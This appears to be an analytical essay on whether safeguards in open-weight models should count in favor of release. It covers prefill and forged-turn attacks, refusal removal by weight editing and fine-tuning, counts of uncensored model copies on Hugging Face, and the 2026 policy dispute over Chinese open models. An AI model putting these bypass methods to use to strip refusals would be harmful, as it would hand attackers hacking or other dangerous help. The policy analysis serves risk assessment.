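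The smallest of the three is not always s_F. In Struppek and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS usually gave better answers with a prefill than with its refusal direction removed, so an assessor who had tested only the edited copy might have underestimated the model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a more careful way to remove refusals that is less likely to have had this problem.

Prefills are also practical when there's little time. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware and some experimentation, but a prefill adds only a few words to each test. If the developer's service blocks prefills before the release, the developer can lift the block for the assessor, just as American companies turned off their filters for CAISI.

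A test on bare weights can also check a developer's claim to have trained a model to resist forgery. The assessor could make the same number of attempts with and without forged turns, and report those two results and the result for edited weights separately. A single combined score would hide whether the training had worked.

### Rules for deciding on release

Companies have begun to set conditions for release, but the conditions differ in how much they depend on safeguards that an operator can remove.

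Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company, which had trained the model to find software flaws, wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* adds that Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

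The warnings were probably the more lasting benefit of the delay, at least for organizations that used them to repair their software in time, because an attacker can undo stronger refusals but not those repairs.

Other Chinese companies relied less on refusals. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Of these measures, only Alibaba's keeps filters and account controls in force for everyone who uses the model.

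DeepSeek has adopted a more general policy, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, which cites Reuters. The policy defines several levels of risk, with stricter safety requirements at each level. The risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model surpasses the world's best systems on certain risks, DeepSeek will hold it back until the company has established a margin of safety. DeepSeek had previously published nearly all its large models.

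How strict this rule is in practice depends on whether DeepSeek compares its model with rivals with refusals on or off. Suppose its model could complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses half of them, while the best rival completes 60% with its safeguards off. DeepSeek's model would score 40% with refusals on and appear to be behind, but with refusals off it would be 20 points ahead and the rule would apply. The comparison without refusals is the relevant one for a model that anyone will be able to download.

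The rule about surpassing the world's best systems may also seldom apply to hacking. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on individual hacking tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. If DeepSeek stays that far behind, its models could become much more dangerous without ever surpassing the best systems, so protection would depend mostly on the requirements at its other risk levels.

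Thinking Machines Lab favors widening access in stages. Customers might begin with a monitored API, then get a service that lets them fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and finally receive the weights if the evidence supports it. The fine-tuning stage helps assessors because outsiders can test modified versions while the company can still stop them. But a lack of misuse on a monitored service is only modest evidence about what will happen after release, since people who plan serious harm have good reason to wait for a version that nobody monitors. The company says it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

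The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader standard. For models that pose systemic risks, it calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It leaves developers to work out which safeguards meet that standard once the weights are public. A filter on the developer's servers clearly doesn't, while training the model to refuse harmful requests might be enough against attackers who only write prompts. It would be hard to argue that refusals are enough against attackers who fine-tune the model.

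## Whether partial resistance should count in favor of release

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse after most forged turns, but an attacker can still remove the refusals by editing the weights. Should the training make the developer more willing to publish those weights? Some people would say no, because it won't stop a determined attacker. Others would say it should count for something, because it makes misuse harder for everyone else. Still others think refusals matter less than whether the model would let attackers do anything they can't already do with models available for download.

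### Judging the model as if its refusals were gone

The case for giving partial resistance no credit is that a release is permanent. A company that finds a weakness in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. But a developer can't revoke copies of weights it has released, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Refusals that withstand every known attack on release day may fail against a new one a year later, so it is safest to assume they will. OpenAI came close to this view when it tested GPT-OSS in biology and hacking with its refusals removed.

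Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a milder position in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. They argue that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk, and that developers should therefore respond to lower levels of dangerous ability in a model whose weights will be public.

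A rule that never counts partial resistance in favor of release weakens a developer's incentive to train against forged turns. The training would not help the developer's case for release, even though it would protect people who use the model through a hosting company.

### Credit for the effort of removing them

Supporters of partial credit accept that experts will get through, but expect most would-be misusers to give up sooner. Let N(c) be the number of people who would misuse a model if getting harmful help took c hours of effort. Training that raises the effort from c_0 to c_1 deters

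N(c_0) − N(c_1)

people. With invented numbers, if 1,000 people would write a prefill but only 50 would spend a week editing weights, the training stops 950 of them. The remaining 50 are probably the most capable and committed, so the training prevents a smaller share of the harm than 95%.

There is some evidence that attackers often lack skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes the researcher Baker as saying that the skill needed to greatly expand attacks with AI "has not caught up with the desire to do so". But this is one person's impression, and it concerns skill at attacking with AI, not skill at removing refusals.

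Assessors also seldom say exactly which attackers they mean. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, nobody can check a claim that a safeguard deters "unskilled" people.

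### One edited copy for everyone

Most people don't have to edit the weights themselves, however. Tse and colleagues note that one person can modify a model and pass the result to a large number of users. Suppose an edit takes 100 hours and 1,000 people use the edited copy. The effort per person is

100 / 1,000 = 0.1 hours

or six minutes. If the developer makes the edit ten times harder, that rises to one hour. The table shows how much the result depends on sharing.

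| People who use the copy | Effort per person, 100-hour edit | Effort per person, 1,000-hour edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1 hours | 1 hour |

Even these averages overstate how much the safeguard protects. The first person to make the edit spends all 100 or 1,000 hours, but everyone else spends only the time it takes to find and download the edited copy. For most people, then, c_1 is the download time. Making the edit harder protects against them only if it deters everyone who would otherwise make an edited copy and share it.

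An edit that took 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, might do that. But current safeguards fall far short, since 100 steps of fine-tuning undid INSEP. Training against forged turns may not make editing any harder.

Something similar has already happened with image generators. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people fine-tuned open models to make sexual images of specific people without their consent. Once someone shared such a model, people with no expertise could easily use it.

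### How many edited copies circulate

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 original edited models and 8,164 repackaged versions, about 2.4 per original. Repackagers compress the models so they can run on ordinary computers.

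Editing has also become easier. Until late 2025, people published about 89 original edited models a month. Then a new tool reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. One account edited models from 72 families in 79 days.

The exact counts are uncertain. A language model sorted the search results, and 10a Labs didn't check its accuracy against human judgments. The company also counted repositories, some of which may hold the same weights, and it couldn't see private copies or those on many other sites. Still, these errors are unlikely to be large enough to reduce the count from thousands to a handful.

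Use is harder to measure than supply. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 models of this kind on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is far more than the 1,000 users in the example above, but one person or program can download a model many times. One model had over 2.5 million downloads, so the average is a poor guide to how often a typical copy is downloaded. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended edited models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious.

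Edited copies don't always comply. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. An attacker who gets a refusal can try again or download another copy.

### What resistance can still achieve

Sites that host models could remove edited copies. This might work better against the people who repackage models than against those who edit them, because three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions. One of the three, which had published 936 of them, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and the flag was a label on the model's page. Stricter removal could make copies harder for a casual user to find, but people could still share them directly.

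The largest models are also expensive to edit and run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, and 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found were for models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware says in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that running an edited copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take an enormous amount of computing power. But Saxe notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the previous model runs on eight Nvidia H200 processors and that compressed versions will need less. 10a Labs also reports that at least one commercial service sells access to edited models, so its customers don't need their own hardware.

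High running costs are a reason to worry less about releasing a model. But a model costs about the same to run whether or not it refuses, so these costs justify counting its resistance in favor of release only where they prevent people from making or testing an edited copy.

Refusals also still work for everyone who doesn't want to remove them. A school or bank that downloads a model wants it to refuse dangerous requests, and the model's resistance to forged turns protects the institution from its own users. This benefit remains even if thousands of edited copies exist. A developer should count it in favor of release, but not as a limit on what a determined operator can do.

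### Comparing with what is already available

If attackers can already download an edited model, the danger of a new release depends partly on how much better the new model is. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They propose that an assessor:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
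2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined left out part of this analysis. The low rating for software flaws predates models that can build complete exploits, so it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

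The comparison changes how much partial resistance is worth. Let q_old be the share of dangerous tasks that a particular attacker can complete with the best help already available to them, and q_new the share they can complete with the new model, using whatever bypass they can manage. The release adds

max(0, q_new − q_old)

Suppose an edited older model completes 50% of the tasks, while the new model completes 20% with its refusals intact and 60% after editing. An attacker who obtains an edited copy of the new model gains 10 percentage points over the edited older model. An attacker who has only the unedited new model gains nothing, because the edited older model already completes more tasks.

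If the older model didn't exist and a web search got both attackers to 10%, the first would gain 50 points and the second only 10, so the refusals would reduce the second attacker's gain by 40 points. Partial resistance is therefore worth most in a model that is well ahead of other open models, but people also have the most reason to edit and share such a model.

Later critics object to using existing models as the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario in which many small additions create a large risk. If each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, 15 releases multiply it by

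1.05^15 ≈ 2.1

although no single release looked alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope, because nobody can withdraw the earlier open models that set the baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision on GPT-OSS, which they say relied on a moving target. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), they propose a tiered system that makes openness depend on demonstrated safety.

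A fixed limit on total risk would answer the boiling-frog objection, and an assessor could still use marginal risk below that limit. Kapoor and colleagues didn't present marginal risk as a complete rule. They say their framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The dispute of 2026

These disagreements became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions on open models in what Fortune (2026) describes as his first post on X. PPC Land counts 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI later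 signed.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that outside researchers can find and repair more weaknesses in open models, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They don't claim that refusals will hold, and their case doesn't depend on counting partial resistance in favor of release.

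Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He wants mandatory safety tests instead for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

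Amodei would use those tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. Resistance could then count in favor of release only if the assessors left the refusals in place.

In September, Anthropic's researchers examined GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). One of these techniques, a prefill in the model's reasoning, worked 92% of the time according to Tom's Hardware. The attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. This may be partly because Anthropic controls its own servers and can ban prefills there.

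Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to attackers. This criticism makes most sense if partial resistance deserves credit for making misuse harder. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the researchers also edited a copy of the model so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. If the same edit would have defeated stronger refusals, the larger problem was releasing a model with those abilities at all.

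Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants smaller security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools that a few closed companies would otherwise control. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October for organizations that run open models. The guidance says that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, as well as its openness. Organizations may have to supply filters, access limits and human oversight themselves. The guidance also recommends checking a cryptographic signature on the model file, because someone may have weakened the model's safeguards before redistributing it. This check helps an organization that wants the genuine file, but it doesn't stop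 someone who wants an edited copy from using one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes policies that favor closed models. It considers restrictions a greater risk than open models because of how restrictions affect innovation and liberty. It accepts that some concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid. Cato's position is a reasonable objection to treating all open models as dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should release a particular model with advanced hacking skills.

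Many participants have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and is preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such scrutiny could lead to safety rules that entrench the largest companies. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect Anthropic's business.

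On the other side, Nvidia sells processors for running open models, Microsoft rents out computers that can run them, and Z.ai helped write a risk framework that applies to its own products. These interests are a reason to want measurements that either side could repeat, though they don't show who is right.

### What would settle the disagreement

How much partial resistance helps depends on how skilled likely attackers are. Researchers could test this by training a model to refuse to discuss a harmless subject, such as baking bread. They would give some participants a version that resists forged turns and others a version that doesn't, and put an edited copy online. If ordinary participants got help equally often with either version, the resistance would deserve little credit. The researchers should report results separately by skill level and give participants a real incentive to keep trying.

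Researchers can more easily observe how fast edited copies spread. They could record how many days pass between a release and the first working edited copy, then test how often the copy refuses and how much ability it has lost. Comparing models trained to resist editing with models that lack this training would show whether it causes a useful delay. The counts by 10a Labs show that many copies exist, but not how soon they appear after a release.

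The lead of closed models over open ones affects how much time defenders gain when a developer withholds weights. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Repeating the same tasks with refusals and filters off would show whether the lead is still shrinking. A few months can matter. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software while Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

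The gain to defenders is the hardest to measure. For software, researchers could measure how many flaws defenders find and repair using an open model and how quickly users install the repairs, then compare this with how quickly attackers can exploit the same flaws. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Users who take weeks to install a repair would be exposed for most of that time.

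Amodei expects attackers to have a larger advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense would take years to deploy. Since researchers can't wait for an attack to test this, they would have to compare how much the model helps people with harmless laboratory tasks with how long health agencies take to develop and distribute a treatment in realistic exercises.
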